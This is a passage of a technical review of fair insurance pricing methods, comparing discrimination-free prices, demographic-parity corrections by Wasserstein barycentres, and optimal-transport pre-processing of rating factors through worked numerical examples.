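Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, propose another meaning of "discrimination-free", under which the price does not respond to small changes in the protected attribute. They code D as a number, multiply it by 1 + ε, and measure how fast the price changes as ε moves away from zero. If the expected claim is a + bx + cd, the pure premium changes at the rate c · E[D | X = x]. They then search for the probability distribution closest to the real one, again in Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which this rate is zero and the expected claim for each x stays the same. They impose the second condition to avoid cross-subsidies.

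For the pure premium, the second condition requires the price to equal E[Y | X = x], which is the unawareness price. So any solution is the same price that proxy discrimination affects. Miao and Pesenti report that no solution exists in the linear case. Their method is meant for premiums with a risk loading, such as the expected claim plus a fifth of the average claim in the worst 10% of cases. They leave indirect discrimination to future research.

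The method can also run without the second condition, but the price then depends on how the insurer codes D. If women are coded −1 and men +1, zero sensitivity in the linear case requires equal weights on the two sexes, and the price equals the discrimination-free price with P* = ½. If women are coded 0 and men 1, all the weight must be on women, so everyone pays the women's price. Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that the numbers assigned to categories are often arbitrary. Depending on them is a serious weakness in a definition meant for attributes like sex and ethnicity.

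Miao and Pesenti simulate a car insurance portfolio with two protected attributes, sex and marital status, and a total sensitivity of 3.07. Making the premium insensitive to sex alone, while keeping expected claims unchanged, raised its sensitivity to marital status from 1.39 to 1.65. Insurers that correct for one attribute at a time can therefore increase sensitivity to another. Requiring zero sensitivity to both attributes worked in this portfolio but may have no solution in others. For those cases, Miao and Pesenti find a separate distribution for each attribute and blend the two, which reduced total sensitivity in the simulated portfolio to 1.64.

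They also compare their premium with a "discrimination-free" one, but the formula they print for it uses the weights P(D = d | X = x), which Lindholm and colleagues designed their price to avoid. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the two proposals differ.

### Neither property implies the other

The discrimination-free price in the health portfolio avoids proxy discrimination but fails demographic parity. Women pay about 36.2 on average and men about 43.0, although women's expected claims are higher (47.5, compared with 35 for men). About 65% of women pay 40 or less, compared with 35% of men.

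These gaps are larger than under the unawareness price, where the averages were 39.6 and 42.8. Under the unawareness price, young customers pay more because they are probably women, which raises the average premium for women and offsets part of the effect of their lower age. Removing proxy discrimination removes this offset. The transfer from men to women also grows, and women now pay about 11 less than their expected claims, compared with about 8 before.

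Lindholm and colleagues use an even simpler portfolio for their proof. Ages are distributed as before, but the expected claim equals the customer's age for both sexes, and men's claims vary more. The best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices therefore all equal age. There is no proxy discrimination, yet women pay 35 on average and men 45, and the correction formula cannot be the cause of this difference. The price also fails equalized odds and predictive parity.

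The same thing can happen with any discrimination-free price except a flat premium. When the weights are fixed in advance or set to portfolio shares, the calculation does not use how X and D occur together, so there is always a portfolio in which people who pay more are also more likely to belong to one group.

For the converse, Lindholm and colleagues need a price that satisfies parity and still uses proxies. They take two rating factors, X₁ and X₂, and a protected attribute D that, for ease of calculation, is a continuous number. All three are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The best-estimate price is

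μ(X, D) = 2X₁ − 3D

Amounts here are relative to the average premium, so they can be negative. An insurer that doesn't use D can still predict it from the rating factors, and the best prediction is (X₁ + X₂)/3. Substituting this for D gives the unawareness price:

μ(X) = 2X₁ − 3 · (X₁ + X₂)/3 = X₁ − X₂

The covariance of X₁ − X₂ with D is 1 − 1 = 0, and all the variables are jointly normal, so the price satisfies demographic parity. But the best-estimate price does not depend on X₂, which appears in the unawareness price only because it helps to predict D. Two customers with X₁ = 1, one with X₂ = 1 and the other with X₂ = −1, have the same expected claims for any given value of D. Yet the first pays 0 and the second pays 2, because the price implicitly uses a higher expected D for the first. In a portfolio with the same distributions of X and of D but no dependence between them, both would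 pay 2. The price therefore fails the definition, so demographic parity does not imply the absence of proxy discrimination.

The discrimination-free price in this portfolio is 2X₁, since the average of D is 0. It has a covariance of 2 with D and so fails parity. Its mean squared error is 19, which is worse than the 13 of the unawareness price and the 15 of a flat premium. People with a high X₁ tend to have a high D, which lowers their claims, and a price of 2X₁ leaves out this effect. The example is artificial, but it shows that the loss of accuracy can be large when D strongly affects claims and the rating factors predict D.

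A price can even satisfy parity while using the protected attribute openly. In another example from the 2024 paper, the claim Y, a single rating factor X and the attribute D are jointly normal, again with mean 0. X has variance 2, while Y and D have variance 1. X has covariance ρ with Y, where ρ lies between 0 and 1, and covariance 1 with D, and Y and D are independent. The best-estimate price is

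μ(X, D) = ρ(X − D)

X can be read as a questionnaire score that tends to be higher for people with a higher D, for reasons unrelated to their claims. Subtracting D removes the irrelevant part of the score. The remainder has a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0 with D, so the price satisfies demographic parity. It also satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, because the claim and the price are jointly independent of D. However, two people with the same score pay different amounts if their D differs, which is direct discrimination.

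If the law forbids the insurer to use D, the unawareness price is ρX/2 and the discrimination-free price is ρX. Both depend on D through the score, so both fail parity. In this portfolio, any price that varies and satisfies parity must use D directly, which breaks the rule against direct discrimination. Methods that reach parity by transforming prices or rating factors separately for each group also take D as an input, and Lindholm and colleagues consider it ambiguous whether the resulting prices avoid direct and proxy discrimination.

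## Post-processing: transforming the fitted prices

In post-processing, the insurer fits the most accurate model of claims it can, including the protected attribute, and then adjusts the resulting best-estimate prices until they satisfy demographic parity. The standard method compares people by their rank within their own group, so a woman whose expected claim is the median for women pays the same as a man whose expected claim is the median for men.

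### Matching prices by rank

The calculation for one policyholder has four steps:

1. Compute the best-estimate price μ(x, d).
2. Find the policyholder's rank, which is the share of their own group whose best-estimate price is no higher.
3. Read off the price at that rank in every group.
4. Average these prices, weighting each group by its share of the portfolio.

Suppose women make up 40% of a portfolio and men 60%. Each row of the table stands for a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men.

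| Rank in own group | Best estimate, woman | Best estimate, man | Parity price | Change for her | Change for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 200 | 300 | 260 | +60 | −40 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 360 | +60 | −40 |
| 3 | 350 | 500 | 440 | +90 | −60 |
| 4 | 450 | 700 | 600 | +150 | −100 |
| 5 (highest) | 700 | 1,100 | 940 | +240 | −160 |

A woman with a best estimate of 350 ranks third among the women. The third-ranked man has a best estimate of 500, so both pay 0.4 × 350 + 0.6 × 500 = 440. The average premium is 520 before and after the correction, so there is no shortfall, unlike with the discrimination-free price. The order within each sex also stays the same. Women's prices change more than men's because women are the smaller group, so the average gives their own prices less weight.

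An insurer could equalise the averages more simply by multiplying every woman's price by 520/400 = 1.3 and every man's by 520/600 ≈ 0.87. The lowest-ranked woman and man would then both pay 260. But the second-ranked woman would pay 390 and the second-ranked man about 347, so the distributions would still differ.

With G_d(m) again standing for the share of group d whose price is m or less, the parity price is

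π(x, d) = Σ_d′ P(D = d′) · G_d′⁻¹( G_d( μ(x, d) ) )

The inner function turns the best estimate into a rank, and each G_d′⁻¹ turns that rank into a price in group d′. Moving from a price in one group to the price at the same rank in another is the optimal transport map between the two distributions, meaning that no other rule turns the first into the second with a smaller average squared change. For example, suppose prices of 100 and 200 have to become 150 and 250. Keeping the order changes each price by 50, so the squared changes add up to 5,000. If 100 instead becomes 250 and 200 becomes 150, they add up to 25,000.

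When prices follow a normal distribution in each group, the map is a straight line. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, work through this case for linear models. Suppose the groups are the same size, women's prices have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and men's have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 100. The parity prices then have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman whose best estimate is 450 and a man whose best estimate is 700 are each one standard deviation above their group's average, so both pay 575.

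### Why no other parity price is more accurate

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, proved that if the price may depend on D, this formula gives the smallest mean squared error of any price that satisfies demographic parity. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently reached a similar result that also covers predictions with several components.

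The proof begins by splitting the error of a price π into two parts:

E[(Y − π)²] = E[(Y − μ(X, D))²] + E[(μ(X, D) − π)²]

The first part is the same for every price, and the second is the error that the correction adds. The most accurate parity price is therefore the one closest to the best estimate.

Parity requires π to have the same distribution, call it ν, in every group. Turning group d's prices into ν costs an average squared change of at least W²(G_d, ν), the squared Wasserstein distance, and the transport map achieves this minimum. The smallest possible added error is therefore

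min over ν of Σ_d P(D = d) · W²(G_d, ν)

The solution to this problem is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' price distributions. It is easy to find because the Wasserstein distance compares prices rank by rank. At each rank, the price with the smallest weighted average squared distance from the groups' prices is their weighted average. The insurer calculates this average in step 4.

For two groups, the added error is the product of their shares and the squared distance between their price distributions. In the five-price example, the squared distance is 53,000, so the correction adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 53,000 = 12,720 to the mean squared error. Transporting both groups to another common distribution ν would also give parity, but would increase the error further by the squared distance W² between ν and the barycentre.

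The theorem requires each group's prices to have a density, so no single price can apply to a positive share of the group. It also covers only prices that may depend on D. An insurer that may not use D when quoting needs a different rule, and Chzhen and Schreuder found that such a rule ends up estimating D.

### The correction in the health portfolio

In the health portfolio, men's best-estimate prices have the same distribution as women's ages, because men are ten years older on average and their expected claims are their age minus 10. Without the pregnancy costs, the best-estimate price would therefore satisfy parity, even though it charges women and men of the same age differently. The correction only has to adjust for the extra 20 in pregnancy costs for women aged 20 to 40.

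A woman aged 30 has a best estimate of 50, which is higher than or equal to that of 55% of women. The men's price at that rank is 36.3, so she pays (50 + 36.3)/2 = 43.1. The same steps give these prices at other ages:

| Age | Best estimate, woman | Parity price, woman | Best estimate, man | Parity price, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30.0 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 50 | 43.1 | 20 | jumps from 20 to 30 |
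| 40 | 60 | 60.0 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 43.1 | 40 | 46.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 50 | 54.2 |

Women and men of the same age still pay different amounts. The two sexes have different mixes of ages, and the corrected prices achieve parity by making the totals at each price level match.

Lindholm and colleagues applied a simpler version of this correction to the portfolio. They used the plain mixture of women's and men's prices as the common distribution, which averages the share of people at each price, whereas the barycentre averages the price at each rank. The mixture gave a mean squared error of 153.0, against 100 for the best estimate. They noted that the barycentre would do better but did not calculate its error. By numerical integration, the squared distance between women's and men's best-estimate prices is about 177. The barycentre therefore adds a quarter of this, about 44, for a total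 error of about 144.

Both figures are well below the unawareness price's 197.2. The parity price can be more accurate, despite having to satisfy parity, because it uses the customer's sex to find their rank, whereas the unawareness price uses only age. The insurer could also get parity by applying the same correction to unawareness prices, but the theorem's guarantee of accuracy would no longer apply.

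### Gaps and ties

In the health portfolio, women's best estimate jumps from just under 20 to 40 on their twentieth birthday, so no woman has a best estimate between those values. A man just under 30 has the same rank as a woman just under 20, and both pay a premium of just under 20. A man just over 30 has the same rank as a woman whose best estimate is just over 40, so his premium is (20 + 40)/2 = 30. The jump in women's best estimates therefore raises a man's premium by 10 on his thirtieth birthday. Parity still holds, since nobody of either sex pays between 20 and 30.

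Ties are a more serious problem. Many tariffs put customers into a limited number of classes, so large numbers of people have exactly the same price and no unique rank. Suppose that women and men each make up half the portfolio and there are only two prices:

- 60% of women have a price of 300 and 40% have a price of 500.
- 30% of men have a price of 300 and 70% have a price of 500.

If everyone of the same sex with the same price gets the same corrected price, only a flat premium can satisfy parity. To avoid a flat premium, the insurer has to split people whose prices are tied. The standard solution, from Lindholm and colleagues, is to draw a random rank for each person from the range of ranks that their price covers. A woman with a price of 300 gets a rank between 0 and 0.6. If it is below 0.3, the man at the same rank also has a price of 300, and she pays 300. If it is above 0.3, the man's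 price is 500, and she pays 400. As a result, 30% of each sex pay 300, 30% pay 400 and 40% pay 500. Because the draw is random, one woman can pay 300 and another 400 even if their records are identical.

Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random amount, such as a number between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to each fitted price before ranking. The noise barely changes the fitted price, but it determines the rank among people who are tied, so in this example it would still determine whether a woman pays 300 or 400. An insurer with a class tariff has to choose between this lottery, which it would probably struggle to defend to a customer, and a price that only approximately satisfies parity.

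### What an insurer can guarantee from a finite sample

In practice, the insurer has to estimate each group's price distribution. Chzhen and colleagues estimate these from a second sample of policyholders, with rating factors and protected attributes but no claims, so an insurer could include recent customers whose claims it does not yet know. They split each group's sample in half and use one half to find ranks and the other to find the price at each rank.

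The procedure comes with a guarantee about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between any two groups. The guarantee holds for any distribution of claims and any fitted model, even a poor one, provided that the sample and future customers come from the same distribution. If n is the size of the smaller group's sample:

- averaged over all the samples the insurer might have drawn, the gap is at most 2/(n + 2), and it is zero if the two groups' samples are the same size;
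- given the sample the insurer actually has, the gap is at most 6/√(n + 1) on average.

The first bound is very small, but it allows errors in different samples to cancel out. The second bound is more relevant because an insurer draws one sample and uses it for every customer. It is 0.19 for 1,000 people, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.02 for 100,000. The unawareness price in the health portfolio has a gap of 0.19 without any correction, so the guarantee is of little use for a small insurer or a small ethnic group. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.

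A guarantee of accuracy needs more assumptions. First, large errors in the fitted model must be very unlikely for every type of customer, with a typical error that shrinks at the rate 1/√b as the claims data grow, where b is a number that grows with the data. Second, the density of each group's prices must lie between two positive constants. The random noise must also be small enough. The average distance between the estimated parity price and the true one is then at most a constant times the largest of

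1/√b, Σ_d P(D = d)/√N_d, √(K/N)

Here N_d is the size of the sample from group d, K is the number of groups, and N is the size of the sample used to estimate their shares. The first term, the error of the claims model, usually dominates because data without claims are easier to collect.

The assumption about the density is strong. A density that never falls below a positive constant implies that prices have a maximum and no gaps in their range, and the health portfolio's prices have neither property. Chzhen and colleagues expect a weaker condition to be enough, but they consider the upper limit on the density necessary, and a tariff with a few fixed prices violates it.

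They also tested the method on five datasets, none from insurance, and it produced the smallest gap of all the methods compared. On data about 1,994 US communities, a random forest predicting violent crime had a gap of 0.45 between communities with larger and smaller Black populations. The correction reduced this to 0.08 but raised the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.033. With random forests, the method's error was on average about 12% higher than the best-known competitor's across the five datasets, and its gap was about 53% smaller.

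### Partial corrections and chosen shapes

An insurer may not want to move to parity in one step. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, average the original price and the parity price:

π_ε(x, d) = (1 − ε) · π(x, d) + ε · μ(x, d)

Setting ε to 0 gives the parity price and setting it to 1 gives the best estimate. The average premium stays the same throughout, so an insurer could lower ε over several years without changing its total income. The Wasserstein distance between the groups shrinks in proportion to ε, and the added error is (1 − ε)² times that of full parity. In the health portfolio this gives

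| ε | Wasserstein distance between the sexes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 111 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 125 |
| 0 | 0 | 144 |

Moving prices halfway to demographic parity adds only a quarter of the error that full parity would add, because each person's price moves half as far and the error is based on squared changes. Hu and colleagues state the (1 − ε)² rule for the whole error, but it can only hold for the added part. Otherwise the best estimate would have an error of zero.

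A partial correction can reduce one measure of disparity and leave another unchanged. If every woman has a price of 100, every man has a price of 200 and the groups are the same size, halving the difference while keeping the average price the same gives 125 and 175. The Wasserstein distance falls from 100 to 50, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap stays at 1 until the prices are equal, so a regulator using that test would see no improvement.

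Hu and colleagues also let the user choose the shape of the final distribution, such as a normal curve for university grades. They first compute the barycentre, then find the member of the chosen family closest to it in Wasserstein distance, and give each person the value at their existing rank in that distribution. The extra error is the squared distance between the barycentre and the chosen distribution, so it's small if the shape fits well. The total premium may change, but only a little if the two distributions are close.

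One reason for doing this is to help subgroups that the data do not identify. Hu and colleagues predicted who had public health insurance in US census data and corrected for whether people earned less than $45,000. They then measured the gap for people earning less than $15,000, whom the correction had not identified. It fell from 0.328 to 0.213 with the ordinary barycentre and to 0.120 with a beta distribution as the target. The beta distribution reduced the gap further only by bringing the predictions closer together. Moving to it from the barycentre applies the same increasing function to everyone, so it cannot change the order of people's predictions.

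### Correcting for several attributes

If the law protects both sex and ethnicity, the insurer can treat each combination, such as women from a particular ethnic group, as a separate group and use the same formula. But some combinations may contain few people, and the insurer cannot correct fully for one attribute and partially for the other. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, correct for one attribute at a time. The insurer ranks people within each sex and applies the formula, then repeats both steps on the corrected prices using ethnic groups.

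In their tests on simulated data, making predictions fair on two attributes sometimes widened the gap on a third, much as in Miao and Pesenti's simulation. The insurer therefore has to correct for every protected attribute and then check the result.

Hu and colleagues claim that the order of the corrections makes no difference to the final prices. With the ranks they use, this is not true in general. Take four equally large groups, defined by sex and by ethnicity (a or b), whose members have almost identical prices:

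| Group | Best estimate | Sex first, then ethnicity | Ethnicity first, then sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Women, b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Men, a | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Men, b | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the insurer corrects for sex first, it matches the lower-priced half of the women (0) with the lower-priced half of the men (2), and both pay 1. The higher-priced halves (1 and 5) both pay 3. Half of each ethnic group now pays 1 and half pays 3, so correcting for ethnicity changes nothing. If the insurer corrects for ethnicity first, the lower-priced halves of a and b are women (0 and 1), who pay 0.5, and the higher-priced halves are men (2 and 5), who pay 3.5. Correcting for sex then brings everyone to 2.

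The claim relies on the fact that a barycentre of barycentres is the overall barycentre. But each step ranks all women together, whatever their ethnicity, and the distribution for all women is not the barycentre of the distributions for the two ethnic groups. In the example, correcting for sex first gives prices that satisfy parity for sex and for ethnicity separately, yet women in group b pay three times as much as women in group a. Hu and colleagues add up the gaps for each attribute, so their measure would show no unfairness. An insurer that wants parity across combinations of attributes should apply the formula to the combined groups, which gives everyone in the example a price of 2.

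Hu and colleagues tested the sequential method on real data by predicting the logarithm of income for 600,041 people in ten southern US states, with sex and race as protected attributes. By their own measure, the correction reduced the combined gap from 0.378 to 0.019, while the mean squared error rose from 0.547 to 0.596. The intermediate step of correcting for race alone lowered the average prediction for women outside the minority group, who might reasonably object if the correction for sex came later. Hu and colleagues found that adding a partial correction for sex at the same time as the one for race kept women's average prediction unchanged. With premiums, people would instead object to a higher prediction, because they want to pay less.

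### French motor policies

In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), Charpentier, Hu and Ratz applied the barycentre to French motor insurance. They kept policies that had run for more than nine-tenths of a year, 7,973 with a male main driver and 4,464 with a female one. Their models predicted the probability of a claim in a year, which is proportional to the pure premium if every claim costs the same. The predictions averaged 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women.

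A logistic regression, a gradient boosting model and a random forest were fitted, and each was then corrected for sex. The table shows how the correction changes the result for a driver whose original probability was 10% or 20%. The first row shows the result of multiplying each sex's prices by a single factor.

| Correction | Man at 10% | Woman at 10% | Man at 20% | Woman at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
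| Single factor | 9.46% | 11.12% | 18.91% | 22.25% |
| Logistic regression | 9.83% | 10.38% | 19.50% | 20.77% |
| Gradient boosting | 9.66% | 10.49% | 18.68% | 21.63% |
| Random forest | 8.92% | 12.80% | 18.26% | 21.12% |

The factors in the first row are 0.94 for men and 1.11 for women. They don't match the averages, which imply about 0.97 and 1.06, so this row probably exaggerates the simple correction. The other rows show how much the result depends on the fitted model. The correction raises the premium for a woman at 10% by 4% with logistic regression and by 28% with the random forest.

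The corrections for age differed even more between models. For a driver over 65 with an original probability of 20%, the corrected figure was 19.78% with logistic regression, 23.79% with gradient boosting and 12.54% with the random forest. This is probably because few drivers have probabilities that high, especially in a small group, so the price at a high rank depends on a handful of people. Charpentier and colleagues show that insurers can apply the method to a real portfolio, but they report neither the accuracy of the corrected prices nor the remaining gap between groups.

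### Equal prices with different causes

In the health portfolio, women aged 30 and women aged 50 both have a best estimate of 50. The younger women's figure includes 20 for possible pregnancy costs, whereas the older women's reflects only their age. The correction uses only the best estimate and the customer's sex, so both groups pay 43.1. Lindholm and colleagues object that if the aim is to share pregnancy costs between the sexes, there is no reason to give 50-year-old women the same discount. They conclude that insurers should use post-processing with great care, since customers and policymakers may not accept such corrections.

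Demographic parity concerns only the price, not its causes. The two women cost the insurer the same on average and would have paid the same before the correction. Charging them different amounts could still satisfy parity, but it would reduce accuracy, because the most accurate parity price depends only on the best estimate and the group. An insurer using this method therefore can't also claim to be correcting for a particular cost.

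A 40-year-old woman has a best estimate of 60, including the full 20 for pregnancy, but gets no discount because her rank is so high that the man at the same rank also has a best estimate of 60. A 41-year-old woman has no pregnancy costs and a best estimate of 41, but she pays only 32 because the man at her rank has a best estimate of 23. The discount depends on how far women's and men's prices differ at a given rank, which may be unrelated to why an individual woman's costs are high.

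Lindholm and colleagues also note that the parity price, like the discrimination-free price, can be written as an average of best estimates over the groups. The discrimination-free price averages over men and women of the same age, whereas the parity price matches them by rank, and women of different ages can share a rank. A man aged about 46 has the same rank as women aged 30 and women aged 50, so the insurer can't say which of them his premium is based on. If the aim is to share pregnancy costs, the discrimination-free price works better. It is 15 below the best estimate for the 30-year-old woman and 5 below that for the 50-year-old, but it does not satisfy parity.

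## Pre-processing: transforming the rating factors

In pre-processing, the insurer transforms the rating factors so that they contain no information about the protected attribute, then fits its claims model to the transformed factors. These still include a version of each customer's age, so pre-processing can distinguish a 30-year-old woman from a 50-year-old woman even if both have the same best estimate, which post-processing cannot do.

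### Keeping the residual

The simplest method regresses each rating factor on D and keeps only the residual, the part that the regression does not explain:

X* = X − (b₀ + b₁D)

Xin and Huang, in *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, call the residuals "orthogonal predictors". When D has two values, the regression predicts the average of the person's own group, so the residual is the person's value minus that average. In the health portfolio, a 30-year-old woman has a residual of 30 − 35 = −5, and a 40-year-old man has 40 − 45 = −5. The two age distributions have the same shape, so the residuals have the same distribution for both sexes, and any price computed from them satisfies parity.

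The method works here only because the age distributions of women and men differ only in their averages. Suppose instead that half the women in a car portfolio drive 8,000 miles a year and half drive 12,000, while half the men drive 2,000 and half 18,000. Both sexes average 10,000, so the residuals are ±2,000 for women and ±8,000 for men. These residuals have zero correlation with sex, but a decision tree, which splits customers by ranges of a factor, could use them to separate the women from the men exactly.

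Simpler models can also fail. Suppose the residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 for women and 15 for men.

- If the price is a linear function of the residual, the average premiums are equal, but men's premiums are three times as spread out.
- If the price is proportional to e^(0.05X*), as in the multiplicative tariffs that insurers often use, men pay 28% more on average.

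Residuals therefore guarantee only the weak version of parity, and only for linear prices. Xin and Huang acknowledge that the method removes only linear correlation. If the law protects both sex and ethnicity, a regression with a separate effect for each also misses any difference specific to a particular combination of them.

The mileage example also shows what a better method would keep. Each residual, in thousands of miles, splits into two parts:

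| Customer | First part | Second part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, low mileage | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Woman, high mileage | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Man, low mileage | −5 | −3 | −8 |
| Man, high mileage | +5 | +3 | +8 |

The first part is −5 for half of each sex and +5 for the other half, so it is independent of sex, and so is the second part. But the two parts have the same sign for every man and opposite signs for every woman, so together they reveal sex. *Convergence Results for Approximation with independent Variables* (Delbaen and Majumdar, 2024) proves that, under technical conditions, a residual can always be written as a sum of parts that are each independent of D. An insurer can safely use one of these parts, but not all of them together.

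### Mapping every group to one distribution

The transport method keeps something like the first part. It takes the joint distribution of the rating factors in each group, F_d, and moves every group to a single common distribution, F₊. The insurer

1. chooses F₊,
2. finds for each group the optimal transport map T_d that turns F_d into F₊,
3. replaces each customer's factors x with x₊ = T_d(x),
4. fits a model of claims to x₊ alone, leaving out D and the original factors,
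5. asks each new customer for D, applies the map for that group and reads off the price.

With one continuous factor, the map matches people by rank within their own group, as it does for prices in post-processing.

Lindholm and colleagues show that the resulting price satisfies demographic parity. The transformed factors have the distribution F₊ in every group, so they are independent of D, and so is anything computed from them, whatever the model's type or accuracy. An insurer can also fit one model for the number of claims and another for their size, and the product of the two predictions will still satisfy parity. Post-processing the two models separately would not guarantee this, because two predictions can each be independent of D while their product is not.

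The fourth step is essential. If the factors are continuous, the map is reversible once someone's group is known, so anyone who has a customer's original and transformed ages can work out the customer's sex. When Lindholm and colleagues fitted a model to transformed age and sex together, its mean squared error was 100.6, almost the same as the best estimate's 100. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from leaving out sex afterwards, not from the transformation.

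### The age shift in the health portfolio

For the health portfolio, Lindholm and colleagues choose a normal distribution of ages with mean 40 and standard deviation 10. The map adds five years to every woman's age and subtracts five from every man's.

Take customers with a transformed age of z. The women are really z − 5 years old, and they cost z − 5, plus 20 if they are between 20 and 40. The men are really z + 5 years old, and they cost z + 5 − 10 = z − 5. There are equal numbers of each at every z, so the price is

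z − 5, plus 10 when z is between 25 and 45.

| Age | Best estimate, woman | Price, woman | Best estimate, man | Price, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Women aged 20 to 40 pay 10 less than their best estimate, men aged 30 to 50 pay 10 more, and everyone else pays their best estimate. Both sexes pay 41.25 on average. The customers at each price cost the insurer that much on average, so there is no shortfall. For example, a woman of 30 and a man of 40 both pay 40, and their best estimates are 50 and 30.

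Women of 50 get no discount under pre-processing, unlike under post-processing. Lindholm and colleagues therefore find the result easier to interpret, but they concede that pre-processing spreads the pregnancy costs of women aged 20 to 40 to men aged 30 to 50 instead of men of the same age, which is hard to justify.

About 62% of each sex pays 10 more or 10 less than their best estimate, which raises the mean squared error by 62.5, to 162.5. Lindholm and colleagues' simulation gave 162.7. This error is lower than that of the unawareness price (197.2) but higher than that of the best post-processed price (about 144).

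### What happens when the ages are swapped

The age shift beats the unawareness price because men's ten extra years of age happen to cancel their lower costs. The shift therefore matches women with men whose costs differ from theirs only by pregnancy.

Lindholm and colleagues then swap the age profiles, so that women have a mean age of 45 and men of 35, and keep the expected claim at each age and sex the same. The map now makes women five years younger and men five years older. At a transformed age of z, women are actually z + 5 years old and cost z + 5, plus 20 if they are between 20 and 40. Men are actually z − 5 years old and cost z − 15. The price is z − 5, plus 10 when z is between 15 and 35. Every woman pays 10 less than her best estimate, or 20 less if she is between 20 and 40, and every man pays at least 10 more. The mean squared error rises to 290.6, against 197.1 for the unawareness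 price.

Lindholm and colleagues explain that the insurer chooses the map using only the rating factors and sex. Without claims data, it cannot tell whether the map will bring together people with similar or very different costs.

But most of the increase comes from parity itself. In the swapped portfolio, women cost 51 on average and men 25. Any parity price has the same average for both, which alone adds at least 13² ≈ 170 to the error. No parity price can therefore have an error below about 270, and the age shift's error is within 21 of that.

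Lindholm and colleagues argue that the insurer should not use claims to choose the map, because doing so could reintroduce discrimination through the choice of model. Parity does not depend on this rule, since mapping every group to any common distribution achieves it. *Federated Calculation of the Free-Support Transportation Barycenter by Single-Loop Dual Decomposition* (Lin and Ruszczyński, 2025) describes a procedure that moves the rating factors and the claims together to the barycentre of the groups' joint distributions. The insurer can then train any model on the result. But a new customer has no claims yet, so the insurer would need another rule to transform that person's factors.

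### Choosing the common distribution

Every choice of F₊ gives parity, so the insurer needs another reason to prefer one. Lindholm and colleagues tried two in the health portfolio. One was the normal distribution centred on 40, which is the barycentre of the two age distributions, and the other was the mixture of women's and men's ages. Under the mixture, the shift depends on age. For example, a woman's age of 20 becomes 23.2, and 50 becomes 56.8.

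The errors were almost identical, 162.72 and 162.77, as they should be with a single continuous factor and a flexible model. The transformed age only indicates a person's rank within their own sex, and a flexible model can adapt to any scale that keeps the order.

The choice of scale matters when the model is less flexible. Suppose the two groups are the same size and, at a given rank within each group, women's cars are worth €10,000 and men's €40,000. The barycentre puts both at €25,000 if the insurer measures value in euros, but at €20,000 if it uses logarithms. A model that is linear in the logarithm of value would give different prices in the two cases.

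An obvious aim is to change the factors as little as possible. *Approximation with Independent Variables* (2022) proves that, among all variables independent of D, there is one with the smallest average squared distance from the original factors. Lindholm and colleagues doubt that this is always the right aim. With several factors, the distance also depends on the units. If age is in years and car value in euros, a €1,000 difference in value outweighs any possible difference in age.

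Xin and Huang use the disparate impact remover, which takes the median of the groups' values at each rank. If three groups of equal size have values of 20, 30 and 70 at the same rank, the median is 30 and the barycentre is 40. The median is less sensitive to one unusual group, but it gives a small group as much influence as a large one.

Insurers with different customers will use different shifts, whichever rule they follow. A woman of 30 counts as 35 in the first health portfolio and as 25 in the swapped one. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that insurers could instead derive the map from the whole market. All insurers would then use the same shift, and parity would hold across the market, but not necessarily within each portfolio.

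### Postcodes and other categories

A category such as a postcode has no natural order, so there are no ranks to match. Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men live in postcode A, and everyone else lives in B. If the common distribution has 60% in A, the insurer has to record one in seven of the women in A as living in B, and one in five of the men in B as living in A. The data give no basis for choosing these people, so the insurer has to pick them at random, as post-processing does with tied prices.

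With three or more postcodes, the insurer also has to decide where to move people. The transport map moves them as short a distance as possible, which requires a definition of distance between postcodes. The insurer could use kilometres, but neighbouring postcodes can have very different claims. Using the difference in average claims instead would make the map depend on claims again. Lim and colleagues regard transport maps as generally ill-defined for categorical factors and restrict their own version to continuous ones.

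Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, replace each category with shares that add up to one, such as 70% A, 20% B and 10% C. They then transport the shares to work out what a person's data would have been in another group. Shares are continuous, so the distance between two sets of them is easier to define than the distance between two categories. An insurer whose tariff needs a single postcode would still have to turn the shares back into a postcode.

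### Many factors at once

The disparate impact remover treats one factor at a time, so it can fail to achieve demographic parity. Suppose half of each sex is young, and the young women and older men live in the city while the older women and young men live in the country. Age and place of residence are then each independent of sex, so correcting them one at a time changes nothing, even though together they identify everyone's sex.

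The joint map avoids this problem because it works on combinations of factors. If the common distribution has a quarter of customers in each combination of age and residence, the map has to change one factor for half of all customers.

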